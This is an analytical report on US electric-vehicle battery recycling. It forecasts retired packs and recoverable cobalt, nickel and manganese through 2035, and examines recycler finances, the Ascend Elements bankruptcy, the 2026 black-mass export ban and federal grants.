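Few batteries are retiring so far because few electric cars are old. Americans bought about a million electric cars between 2010 and 2018, according to Michigan Public (2026), and now buy more than a million a year. If the first million retire over nine years, the same time it took to sell them, about 110,000 packs will retire each year. An estimate of about 100,000 a year seems reasonable for now, including packs from newer cars wrecked in crashes.

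Forecasts for the 2030s differ widely, even for the whole world:

- The International Council on Clean Transportation, in a report by ICCT (2023), estimated that 1.2 million electric-vehicle batteries would reach the end of their lives in 2030 and 14 million in 2040. The IEA's *Battery Circularity*, written with the European Patent Office, gives the same numbers.
- The research firm BloombergNEF expects just over 300 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 4.6 million batteries, in 2035, according to the World Resources Institute.
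- S&P Global (2026) forecasts 330 GWh by 2030 and 1,430 GWh by 2037. Steady growth between those dates would give about 940 GWh in 2035, three times BloombergNEF's figure.

Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how long batteries last. S&P Global assumes that electric cars last 7 to 12 years, so the batteries retiring in 2035 would come from cars sold between 2023 and 2028. The IEA expects a lag of roughly 15 years between sale and retirement, so those batteries would come from cars sold around 2020, when sales were far lower.

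The evidence so far suggests longer battery lives. Michigan Public reported that most ten-year-old electric cars in the United States still have their original batteries, although there are few cars that old to study. Newer cars keep an average of 95 percent of their range after five years, according to The Next Web's *New data shows EV batteries are lasting far longer than buyers think*.

A battery removed from a car may also get a second use, such as storing electricity for a building. *Electric vehicle lithium-ion battery recycled content standards for the US* (Dunn, Kendall and Slattery, 2022) includes scenarios in which 10, 25 or 50 percent of retired batteries get a second use. The IEA is cautious about this market because testing and dismantling old packs costs money and new batteries keep getting cheaper. It expects resale of whole cars to matter more. If a used car is sold abroad,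 the metal in its battery may become available years later and in another country.

The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University estimates that 341,000 batteries will be available for recycling in the United States by 2030. ICCT's *Will the U.S. EV battery recycling industry be ready* implies a lower number, because it concluded that the recycling capacity operating in 2023, about 220,000 packs a year, would be enough for retired vehicle batteries until 2036. ICCT estimated the weight of those batteries from selected materials only, so the number of packs could be somewhat higher.

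The United States accounted for 10 percent of the world's electric-vehicle battery deployment in 2025. If the same share applied to spent packs in 2035, the US would have 460,000 based on BloombergNEF's figure, or about 1.25 million based on S&P Global's, assuming 75 kWh per pack. The higher number is close to the record 1.3 million plug-in cars that Americans bought in 2024, according to InsideEVs, so nearly a full year's sales from around then would have to retire after only 11 years. A middle estimate of 500,000 packs seems more plausible.

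### Working out the supply

The amount of metal that recyclers could recover each year is

packs retired × share collected × metal per pack × yield

In Dunn and colleagues' scenario for rising collection, the rate increases from 65 percent in 2025 to 75 percent in 2035. The 80 percent yield is an assumption for the whole process, including shredding, leaching and separation. Individual steps can have much higher yields, but the losses compound. If five steps each retain 96 percent of the metal, the whole process retains only about 82 percent.

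| | Now | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Packs retired | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share collected | 65% | 75% |
| Typical pack | 50 kWh, NMC622 | 75 kWh, NMC811 |
| Yield | 80% | 80% |
| Cobalt recovered | 490 tonnes | 1,940 tonnes |
| Nickel recovered | 1,460 tonnes | 15,500 tonnes |
| Manganese recovered | 460 tonnes | 1,800 tonnes |

For example, a 75 kWh NMC811 pack contains about 6.5 kilograms of cobalt. Recyclers would collect 375,000 such packs in 2035. These would contain about 2,420 tonnes of cobalt, of which recyclers would recover 80 percent.

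Compared with 2025 consumption, the cobalt would cover 6 percent now and 24 percent in 2035. The nickel would cover 1.6 percent of primary consumption now and 17 percent in 2035, when it would equal 7 percent of total nickel consumption. The manganese would cover 0.07 percent now and 0.3 percent in 2035. Consumption in 2035 could be higher or lower than in 2025.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each figure is a share of 2025 US consumption, counting only primary nickel.

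| 2035 estimate | Cobalt | Nickel | Manganese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 24% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Yield of 90% instead of 80% | 27% | 19% | 0.3% |
| A quarter of the packs are LFP | 18% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Half of the packs are LFP | 12% | 9% | 0.1% |
| All packs are NMC622 instead of NMC811 | 53% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 220,000 packs retire | 11% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 million packs retire | 61% | 43% | 0.7% |

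Raising the yield by ten percentage points would add about 240 tonnes of cobalt and 1,900 tonnes of nickel a year. That gain would be useful, but the number of batteries and their chemistry matter far more. If LFP's share of retired packs rose from zero to 11 percent, it would cancel the gain. Better separation could help in other ways, for instance by making it profitable to recycle batteries that would otherwise go abroad or to a landfill.

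The cobalt figure is especially uncertain because nobody knows exactly which cathodes will be returned for recycling. Many cars from around 2020 have cathodes with more cobalt than NMC811, so 24 percent may be too low. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Battery Recycling Supply Chain Analysis*, sorting batteries by chemistry will be particularly useful for recovering cobalt before 2035, when low-cobalt designs become more common.

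### When LFP would start to matter

LFP batteries will probably reduce the amount of recoverable metal later in the United States than elsewhere. LFP made up over 55 percent of electric-vehicle batteries deployed worldwide in 2025. The IEA reported that its US share was already low and almost halved that year, partly because of tariffs on Chinese imports. Most car batteries sold recently in the United States, which will retire around 2040, should therefore contain nickel.

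After that, the outlook worsens for nickel and cobalt recyclers. Li-Bridge (2024), a US battery-industry alliance, cites a forecast by the consulting firm BCG that iron-based batteries will make up more than half of new US battery sales by 2035. Car batteries sold that year would retire around 2050 if they last 15 years.

But LFP also reduces the need for nickel and cobalt as soon as manufacturers switch, which can temporarily increase the share of demand that recycling covers. In the 2035 estimate, recyclers recover enough metal to make about 22.5 GWh of new NMC811 batteries. Under current policies, the IEA expects about 4,000 GWh of electric-vehicle batteries worldwide in 2035, with less than 5 percent, or under 200 GWh, in the United States. Recycled metal would cover at least 11 percent of the nickel and cobalt needed if all the US batteries were NMC811, and at least 22 percent if half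 were LFP.

Dunn and colleagues' peer-reviewed forecast gives similar figures. It estimates that retired US batteries could meet 15 to 18 percent of the cobalt and 15 to 17 percent of the nickel needed for electric-vehicle batteries in 2035, up from 11 to 12 percent of the cobalt and 10 to 12 percent of the nickel in 2030. These ranges look too narrow. They are 95 percent confidence intervals from 864 combined scenarios, and they probably describe the average scenario better than the range of possible outcomes. An earlier study that Dunn and colleagues cite gave 35 to 93 percent for cobalt in 2040, though it did not account for realistic collection and recovery rates.

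The forecast also dates from 2022, before the US market slowed. Other forecasts from before the slowdown now look too high. Argonne National Laboratory's *Battery Material US Demand* put total US demand for rechargeable batteries at 1,080 GWh in 2030. The IEA's latest figures imply less than 150 GWh for electric vehicles that year under current policies, so grid storage would have to grow enormously for demand to reach Argonne's total. Slower sales reduce demand for new metal now and the supply of spent batteries about 15 years later.

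### Factory scrap

Recyclers currently get more material from battery factories than from old cars. The IEA expects this to continue until the mid-2030s, while NLR's model projects that it will last until 2040. In *An Export Ban Isn’t Enough to Increase Domestic EV Battery Recycling*, Dunn (2026) estimates that North America will produce about 65,000 tonnes of black mass for refining in 2026, from factory losses, vehicles, electronics and grid storage. North America can refine only about 7,000 tonnes of it.

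The 65,000 packs in the estimate of current collection would yield only about 8,000 tonnes of black mass, assuming about a kilogram of graphite per kWh. Most of the rest of the 65,000 tonnes of black mass is probably factory scrap. If all 65,000 tonnes met the 5 percent cobalt minimum in Argus's specification for NMC black mass, it would contain 3,250 tonnes of cobalt, or about 40 percent of annual US consumption. However, some of it is surely LFP, and some comes from Canada and Mexico.

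Scrap also has a built-in limit as a source of supply, because a factory has to buy the metal before it can throw it away. Dunn and colleagues assume that 92.2 percent of the cathode material makes it into cells and that 5 percent of finished cells then fail. The share that ends up in good cells is

0.922 × 0.95 = 0.876

so about 12 percent becomes scrap. To make 100 GWh of good NMC811 cells, a factory would need about 9,800 tonnes of cobalt and would scrap 1,200 tonnes. At an 80 percent yield, recycling returns about 980 tonnes, a tenth of what the factory bought. New factories often waste more, which gives recyclers more to work with but leaves the country needing more metal for each good battery.

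The main estimate leaves out factory scrap because only old batteries can provide metal beyond what factories have recently bought. Recycling scrap is still worthwhile, since it reduces the amount factories have to import later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *North American Battery Recycling Capacity Will Need to Expand* (2026) lists scrap among the main reasons forecasts of recycling needs vary, along with battery life, battery size and international trade.

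### How far this would "secure" the supply

Recycled car batteries could not replace imports of any of the three metals by 2035, but they could provide a useful buffer in a crisis, mainly for cobalt.

The IEA estimates that if the largest supplier of each mineral dropped out of the market in 2035, the remaining supply would cover only 65 percent of the remaining demand for cobalt and less than 55 percent for nickel. If the United States faced the same 35 percent shortage of cobalt, the 24 percent from old batteries would fill about two-thirds of it. The nickel shortage would be more than 45 percent, and the 17 percent from old batteries would fill at most a little over a third of it. If the same shortages happened today, old batteries would fill about a sixth of the cobalt shortage and almost none of the nickel shortage.

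In 2025 the US government sought to buy 7,480 tonnes of cobalt over five years for the national defence stockpile, then cancelled the request. The purchases would have averaged about 1,500 tonnes a year, less than the 1,940 tonnes that spent batteries might provide in 2035.

These comparisons count only cobalt that US users buy as a material. The USGS figures probably leave out most of the metal that arrives inside imported cathode powder, cells and cars. New US electric vehicles in 2025 contained about 120 GWh of batteries. If these were all NMC811, they held about 10,000 tonnes of cobalt, more than the country's recorded consumption, and over 80,000 tonnes of nickel. The metal from old batteries in 2035 would equal about 19 percent of the metal in those new batteries.

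By the same standard, manganese looks more important. The 1,800 tonnes recovered in 2035 could provide nearly a fifth of the roughly 9,600 tonnes needed for 120 GWh of new NMC811 batteries, though it would hardly matter to steelmakers, who have other suppliers. To replace Chinese manganese sulphate, recyclers would have to purify the manganese to battery grade. There is little demand for battery-grade manganese outside the battery industry, and steelmakers can use much cheaper material.

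## What else stands between recovered metal and a secure supply?

US companies can shred far more batteries than they can refine, so domestic recycling is short of capacity to separate the metals. The shortage seems to come less from chemistry than from recyclers' trouble financing and finishing their refineries, buying black mass cheaply enough to profit from it, and turning the recovered metal into cathodes.

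North American plants can shred enough batteries to make about 240,000 tonnes of black mass a year, based on figures in Shanghai Metals Market's *US Imposes Temporary Export Controls on Lithium Battery Black Mass* (2026). Dunn expects 65,000 tonnes to be available in 2026, but thinks the region can refine only 7,000 tonnes. Dunn does not expect refining to catch up until 2030.

### The main recyclers

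Redwood Materials, a Nevada company that Tesla co-founder JB Straubel started in 2017, handles roughly 90 percent of the lithium-ion batteries processed in North America, according to the company's *Redwood begins critical materials recovery in South Carolina, strengthening America’s stockpile*. That is equivalent to 250,000 car batteries a year, according to Blum (2025) in *Tesla cofounder leads U.S. ‘urban mines’ to compete with China*. The Nevada site produced over 60,000 tonnes of materials in 2024. A second site, in South Carolina, opened in late 2025 with an initial capacity of 20,000 tonnes a year.

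Most of those tonnes must be copper, lithium and other materials rather than nickel, cobalt or manganese. Redwood processes about 20 GWh of batteries a year, according to Energy-Storage.news' *US battery recycling in doldrums*, and 20 GWh of NMC cells contain only 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes of nickel, cobalt and manganese combined.

Redwood's figures are also hard to reconcile with Dunn's. Twenty GWh of NMC cells would yield nearly 50,000 tonnes of black mass. If Redwood refined it all, it alone would have about seven times the capacity Dunn estimated for the whole continent. Companies keep their capacities private, so Dunn had to estimate some of them. Redwood may also refine some of its material only partly, because its customers include mining companies that process it further, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Co-Founder's Battery Recycling Plant Starts Production* (2025). The refining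 shortage may still be less severe than Dunn's numbers suggest.

American Battery Technology Company (ABTC), also in Nevada, is much smaller. It opened its first commercial recycling plant in October 2023 and later agreed to sell its accumulated black mass to an unnamed US customer, according to Recycling Today's *ABTC enters black mass purchase agreement with domestic customer*. The company was evidently not yet refining all of its own.

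### Why Ascend Elements failed

Ascend Elements went bankrupt even though at least part of its chemistry worked. In 2025 its plant in Covington, Georgia, made lithium carbonate from recycled batteries that was over 99 percent pure. The company had raised over $1.1 billion before it filed for bankruptcy protection on 9 April 2026, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Why is the US battery recycling market struggling?* (2026). It was the second big US recycler to fail in a year. Li-Cycle had collapsed in May 2025, and the mining company Glencore bought it.

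Ascend's chief executive, Linh Austin, told the court that construction delays, cost overruns and "production constraints" had kept the company from earning enough early revenue. He also blamed swings in metal prices. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Battery recycler with plant east of Atlanta files for bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the Covington plant needed a better utility connection before it could produce more.

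The biggest problem was a second plant, in Hopkinsville, Kentucky, which would have made the precursor for new cathodes. Construction stopped in 2024, and the builders sued for $138 million in unpaid bills in April 2025. That October, the DOE cancelled the unspent part of Ascend's $316 million grant, just over $100 million (Wiseman, 2026, *Contractor Partnership Wins Kentucky Battery Recycling Plant in Chapter 11 Auction*). Work had already halted, but the cancellation made a restart much harder. Ascend also settled with the DOE over at least $16 million in allegedly improper construction billing, which the company had itself disclosed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt Ascend Settles Energy Department’s Overbilling Claims* (2026).

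Better chemistry would probably not have saved the company, because none of these problems is about how to separate cobalt from nickel. However, "production constraints" could include technical trouble that Austin did not describe.

Both plants sold for very little. The builders, who have no recycling business, bought the Kentucky plant, about 60 percent complete, for $31.7 million. ABTC, the losing bidder, objected to the sale. A new company, R3 Lithium, bought the Georgia plant for $3 million in cash plus over $1 million in liabilities, according to the bankruptcy tracker ElevenFlo (2026). Processing Magazine's *R3 Lithium starts commercial recycled lithium carbonate production in Georgia* (2026) reports that R3 kept the plant's leadership team and has restarted lithium carbonate production there. An owner that paid so little for its equipment may be able to profit from a process that could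 not repay Ascend's investors.

### Getting hold of batteries

Straubel told Blum that car batteries are relatively easy to collect because they are too large to throw in the rubbish and usually pass from one business to another. Batteries from phones and other small devices often end up in landfills, where they can start fires.

Damaged batteries are costly to move. After a fire at a grid-storage site in Northern California in January 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency chose ABTC to recycle up to about 100,000 battery modules, all of which need special packaging and transport. ABTC could make products worth about $30 million from them, according to everything PE's *EPA Taps ABTC for Historic Lithium-Ion Battery Recovery Operation*. That is only about $300 per module, before packing, transport and processing costs.

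Recyclers also compete for the better material. *Redwood and Rivian set to expand their EV battery recycling partnership* (Borrás, 2026) describes a deal in which Redwood will collect and recycle scrap from the carmaker Rivian's Illinois factory. Redwood will also take Rivian's retired packs, use them to store electricity and recycle them later. Contracts like this give Redwood a steady supply of batteries whose contents it knows, and leave smaller recyclers with less.

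Reusing batteries also delays the recovery of their metal, and Redwood is reusing more of them. Straubel said in late 2025 that Redwood's storage business was growing faster than its materials business. The company laid off about 135 people, a tenth of its staff, in April 2026 as it shifted further towards storage.

### What a refinery pays and earns

A refinery's largest cost is usually the black mass itself. *Primary material supply configurations and domestic recycling for cost-effective battery material production* models its price per tonne by adding up, for each metal,

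amount of metal × market price × payable

The "payable" is the percentage of the market price the buyer agrees to pay. Suppose a tonne of black mass contains 200 kilograms of nickel at $15 a kilogram and 50 kilograms of cobalt at $40, and the payable is 70 percent. The prices are invented, and the example ignores lithium and any metal lost in processing. The table shows the effect of a 20 percent fall in both metal prices.

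| | Value of the metal | Price of the black mass | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $5,000 | $3,500 | $1,500 |
| Prices fall before the refinery buys | $4,000 | $2,800 | $1,200 |
| Prices fall after it buys but before it sells | $4,000 | $3,500 | $500 |

The refinery has to pay for chemicals, energy, wages, waste treatment and loans out of the amount in the last column. If prices fall while the metal is still in its tanks, the refinery loses two-thirds of that money, even if its process works as well as before. Energy-Storage.news notes that falling prices for new Chinese batteries and components have also reduced the value of recycled material.

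Cleantech Group's *An Overview of the Global Battery Recycling Industry* describes NMC recycling in the United States as barely profitable and LFP recycling as uneconomic. Both can make money in China, helped by larger plants, lower running costs and companies that own several stages of the supply chain.

### How much would cheaper reagents save?

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory modelled the costs of an electrochemical recycling plant that takes in 80,000 tons of battery material a year. Their process uses DEHPA and can purify cobalt to 94.9 percent, well above SLAC's target. The chemicals cost $808 per ton of feed, according to Ames National Laboratory's *Economic analysis of electrochemical lithium-ion battery recycling*, and the plant would break even paying $5.20 per kilogram for the feed.

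At that price, a tonne of feed costs $5,200, and chemicals make up about 13 percent of the combined cost of feed and chemicals. The chemicals' share of the total cost is smaller, because the total also includes labour, energy and equipment. The next table shows the effect of cheaper chemicals, assuming metric tons and no change in yield or other costs.

| Cut in chemical costs | Saving per tonne of feed | New break-even feed price | Saving for the plant per year |
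|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $81 | $5,281 | $6.5 million |
| 25% | $202 | $5,402 | $16 million |
| 50% | $404 | $5,604 | $32 million |

Halving the chemical costs would help the plant no more than an 8 percent drop in the price of its black mass feed. That price can change by much more than 8 percent. The average in China fell from $7,710 per tonne in May 2026 to $5,947 by 20 August, according to S&P Global's *ERI CEO says scrap export curbs create opportunity for US recycling* (2026).

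The saving looks much larger compared with the plant's profit. US black mass cost $5,146 per tonne on 19 August, only $54 below the Idaho plant's break-even price. If the plant bought at that price, a 25 percent cut in chemical costs would raise its margin from $54 to $256 per tonne. The comparison is rough because the break-even price depends on the metal prices and feed type the Idaho team assumed, but it shows why a modest improvement in chemistry might matter a lot to a refinery with thin margins.

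A process that needed less alkali would also produce less sodium sulphate, saving money on both reagents and waste disposal. Laboratory cost estimates often leave out the saving on disposal. *Closed-loop recycling of lithium iron phosphate cathodic powders via citric acid leaching* reviews cost studies of LFP recycling and finds that all of them counted reagents but only 8 percent counted waste management. Fewer than 30 percent included labour, maintenance and overheads.

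Waste costs can also remain after a company goes bankrupt. In Ascend's bankruptcy, Georgia's environmental regulator claimed $750,000 for closing the Covington plant. The regulator settled after R3 agreed to take over the plant's hazardous-waste obligations and maintain a financial guarantee.

### From a flask to a continuous plant

A laboratory process can look profitable because the researchers used unrealistic prices. *Selective Lithium Recovery via Stepwise Transition Metal Crystallization* describes separating lithium from the other metals with a solvent made partly from lactic acid. Treating one kilogram of black mass takes 50 litres of solvent and $62.25 of reagents. The researchers value the resulting products at $39.65 and calculate that the process becomes profitable after two rounds of solvent reuse.

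The products' estimated value, $39.65 per kilogram of black mass, is nearly eight times the US price of nickel-cobalt black mass, about $5.15 a kilogram. If refiners could really earn that much, they would bid far more for it. Reusing the solvent is also costly. Each new cycle needs about $1.25 of fresh ascorbic acid (vitamin C) per kilogram of black mass, more than the $0.81 the Idaho plant spends on all its chemicals, so reusing the solvent more times would not close the gap.

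**Impurities build up in a continuous plant.** A chemist can start each flask with clean liquid, but a plant uses the same liquid for months. If every pass adds an amount *a* of an impurity and the operator replaces a fraction *b* of the liquid, the impurity eventually levels off at

a / b

Suppose each pass adds 0.1 grams of iron per litre and the operator replaces 2 percent of the liquid each time. After ten passes, the liquid will contain about 0.9 grams of iron per litre, which may do no harm. Over several hundred passes, the concentration will approach 5 grams per litre, a problem that a ten-pass laboratory test would not reveal.

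This is one reason companies test a process in stages. Electra Battery Materials, a Canadian company, ran a pilot for a year, longer than SLAC's nine-month project, using black mass from an industry partner. It then completed an engineering study for a recycling plant. Its next step was to test the process under continuous and semicontinuous conditions, according to Recycling Today's *Electra completes feasibility study for battery recycling facility*.

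### From metal to new cathodes

Battery factories need finished cathode powder, and the companies that planned to make it from recycled US metal are behind schedule or bankrupt. Redwood intended to open a cathode plant in Nevada in 2024 and make enough powder for 100 GWh of batteries in 2025. In November 2025 it was still building the plant and had not announced an opening date. Around the same time it cut cathode engineering jobs, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Co-Founder Straubel’s Battery Firm Redwood Cuts Dozens*. Ascend dropped its plan to make finished cathode material in Kentucky before it went bankrupt.

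Most of the critical minerals Redwood recovers therefore go to customers outside the electric-car industry, Straubel told Bloomberg. These sales still help the country's cobalt supply, because a jet-engine manufacturer that buys recycled cobalt needs to import less. But they don't help battery factories that depend on imported cathodes.

Afonso (2026), in *GM Builds First EVs With Cells Using Recycled Nickel, Cobalt, Manganese*, reported in September that General Motors had begun building cars with cells whose cathode metals all came from recycled material. The recycler Cirba Solutions supplied the material in a pilot that used 80 old GM packs. That is probably less than 0.1 percent of the packs retired in the United States each year, so the pilot is far from a national supply.

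### The black mass export ban

On 27 August 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring sellers of black mass to sell all of it to US buyers for one year. Companies can apply for exceptions, for instance if a foreign refinery will process the material and return the metal to the United States. The bureau aims to answer applications within 14 days, according to Argus Media's *US restricts black mass, tungsten scrap exports* (2026).

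The US exported 100,667 tonnes of material in 2025 under the three customs codes that cover black mass. This is more than Dunn's estimate of all the black mass available in North America in 2026, probably because the codes also include other battery scrap.

Northey (2026) explains in *Trump admin moves to block exports of battery scraps and tungsten waste* that recyclers were exporting because they lacked domestic buyers with enough refining capacity. Chinese buyers were also paying more, about $800 per tonne above the US price in August, although shipping and duties would have offset some of the difference.

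The ban should hurt shredders and help refiners. A shredder that exported its black mass now has fewer possible buyers and will probably get a lower price. A refiner with spare capacity can buy black mass for less or charge more to process it. If the US price fell by 10 percent, a refiner would save about $515 per tonne, more than the Idaho plant would save by halving its chemical costs.

Critics doubt that a one-year ban will lead anyone to build a refinery. Dunn argues that investors need a longer guarantee and that the government should have announced a ban several years ahead so companies could prepare. Shredders without a US buyer can store their black mass, ask for an exception or send it to a hazardous-waste landfill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that many recyclers built their businesses around exports and now have to follow both export controls and hazardous-waste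 law.

Beveridge & Diamond's *New U.S. Restrictions on Export of Black Mass from Recycling Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) warns that without foreign refiners there will be "no way to fully recover critical minerals" for the foreseeable future. This seems too strong given Redwood's operations, but it fairly describes the problem for a shredding company that cannot find a refinery with spare capacity.

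Some recyclers support the ban. John Shegerian, who runs Electronic Recyclers International, told S&P Global that the lack of processing capacity is "a false narrative" because existing plants could add shifts. His company recycles electronics at eight sites, most of which run a single shift. But extra shifts at plants that dismantle or shred equipment would not add refining capacity, which Dunn says the region lacks.

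Electra also backs the ban (Cassels, 2026, *Electra backs U.S. black mass ban*). Since its refinery is in Ontario, the company would presumably need an exception to receive American black mass. Torsekar (2026), in *Battery Scrap Has Become a Critical Resource for US Manufacturers*, argues that collecting and processing the scrap in the United States could supply materials that the country would otherwise export for processing.

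The ban also does not cover whole used batteries, so a company that cannot export the powder from a shredded pack could still export the pack intact. The president's order behind the ban would let the Commerce Department extend the ban to finished products such as batteries. Dunn wants the government to require companies to recycle batteries, shred them in the United States and recover a minimum share of the minerals.

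Chinese buyers reacted little to the US export ban at first, as they were waiting to see how many exemptions the United States would grant, according to S&P Global's *China black mass market muted on US export restrictions* (2026). Exports could remain difficult after the ban expires, because countries in the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, are considering whether to add lithium, cobalt and nickel to its list. The United States has not joined the treaty, so members can't trade waste it covers with the United States unless they have a separate agreement.

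### Federal grants

A week before the ban took effect, the DOE selected seven projects to receive up to $500 million in total. Two of them would recycle batteries. The refining company Nth Cycle could receive up to $100 million for a plant in the Southeast. The plant would refine up to 24,000 tonnes of black mass a year, more than three times Dunn's estimate of current North American capacity. Nth Cycle expects to open it by 2029, according to Waste Dive.

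Spread over ten years of full production, Nth Cycle's $100 million grant comes to about $417 per tonne of black mass. That could be worth about as much to Nth Cycle as halving chemical costs would be to the Idaho plant.

Princeton NuEnergy could get up to $50 million towards a $110 million plant in Georgia. It plans to use direct recycling on factory scrap, which would avoid the separation problem. Formation Holdings could receive $100 million to build a plant that makes battery-grade cobalt sulphate, according to EnergyTech's *DOE Awards $500M to 7 Critical Mineral Projects*. If that plant accepts recycled feed, it could buy partly purified cobalt. The other four projects cover lithium extraction and other battery materials.

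Supporters think the policy is incomplete without the grants. Nth Cycle's chief executive, Megan O'Connor, praised the government for keeping minerals in the country but said they "can't be used for new manufacturing" without refining capacity. Dunn makes a similar argument against relying on a ban alone.

The DOE's record may make companies cautious about relying on this money. In 2025 it cancelled more than $700 million in awards under the same programme, saying that some projects had missed milestones or would not advance the country's energy needs. One was ABTC's $57 million grant for a $115 million lithium refinery, which the DOE restored in June 2026 after ABTC won an appeal (Quinn, 2026, *DOE reinstates $57M American Battery grant*). A company that has started building can't easily replace a cancelled grant, and lenders may charge more if they think the DOE could cancel grants again.

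### Where better separation could help most

The strongest argument for research like SLAC's is that it could make poor or mixed black mass worth refining. LFP lacks the three metals SLAC is after and, as *BattOpt (2024)* notes, contains less lithium by mass than other cathodes. When a shredder mixes LFP with NMC, each tonne of black mass contains less valuable metal but may need just as much acid and alkali.

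The next table uses the August US price for nickel-cobalt black mass and the Idaho plant's chemical costs. It assumes the LFP part is worth nothing and the chemicals cost the same for every mixture.

| Share of LFP in the black mass | Value per tonne | Chemicals as a share of that value | Saving from halving chemical costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,146 | 16% | 8% |
| Half | $2,573 | 31% | 16% |
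| Three-quarters | $1,287 | 63% | 31% |

Cheaper chemistry matters more for poorer feeds. The table probably understates how hard mixed feeds are to refine, because the refinery would also have to remove iron and phosphate. A process that tolerated these impurities could save the cost of sorting batteries by chemistry. It would be especially useful to smaller recyclers, who can't count on clean factory scrap from a carmaker. The export ban may also leave more mixed black mass unsold in the United States, at least for a year.

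A cheaper process would still take years to reach a plant. Nth Cycle runs a facility in Ohio and has been selected for federal funding, yet its new refinery may not open until 2029. If SLAC finds a promising route in 2027, recyclers are unlikely to use it at scale before the early 2030s. By then, if Dunn's forecast is right, refineries will have enough capacity and will be competing for black mass, and those with the cheapest chemistry could pay the most for it.
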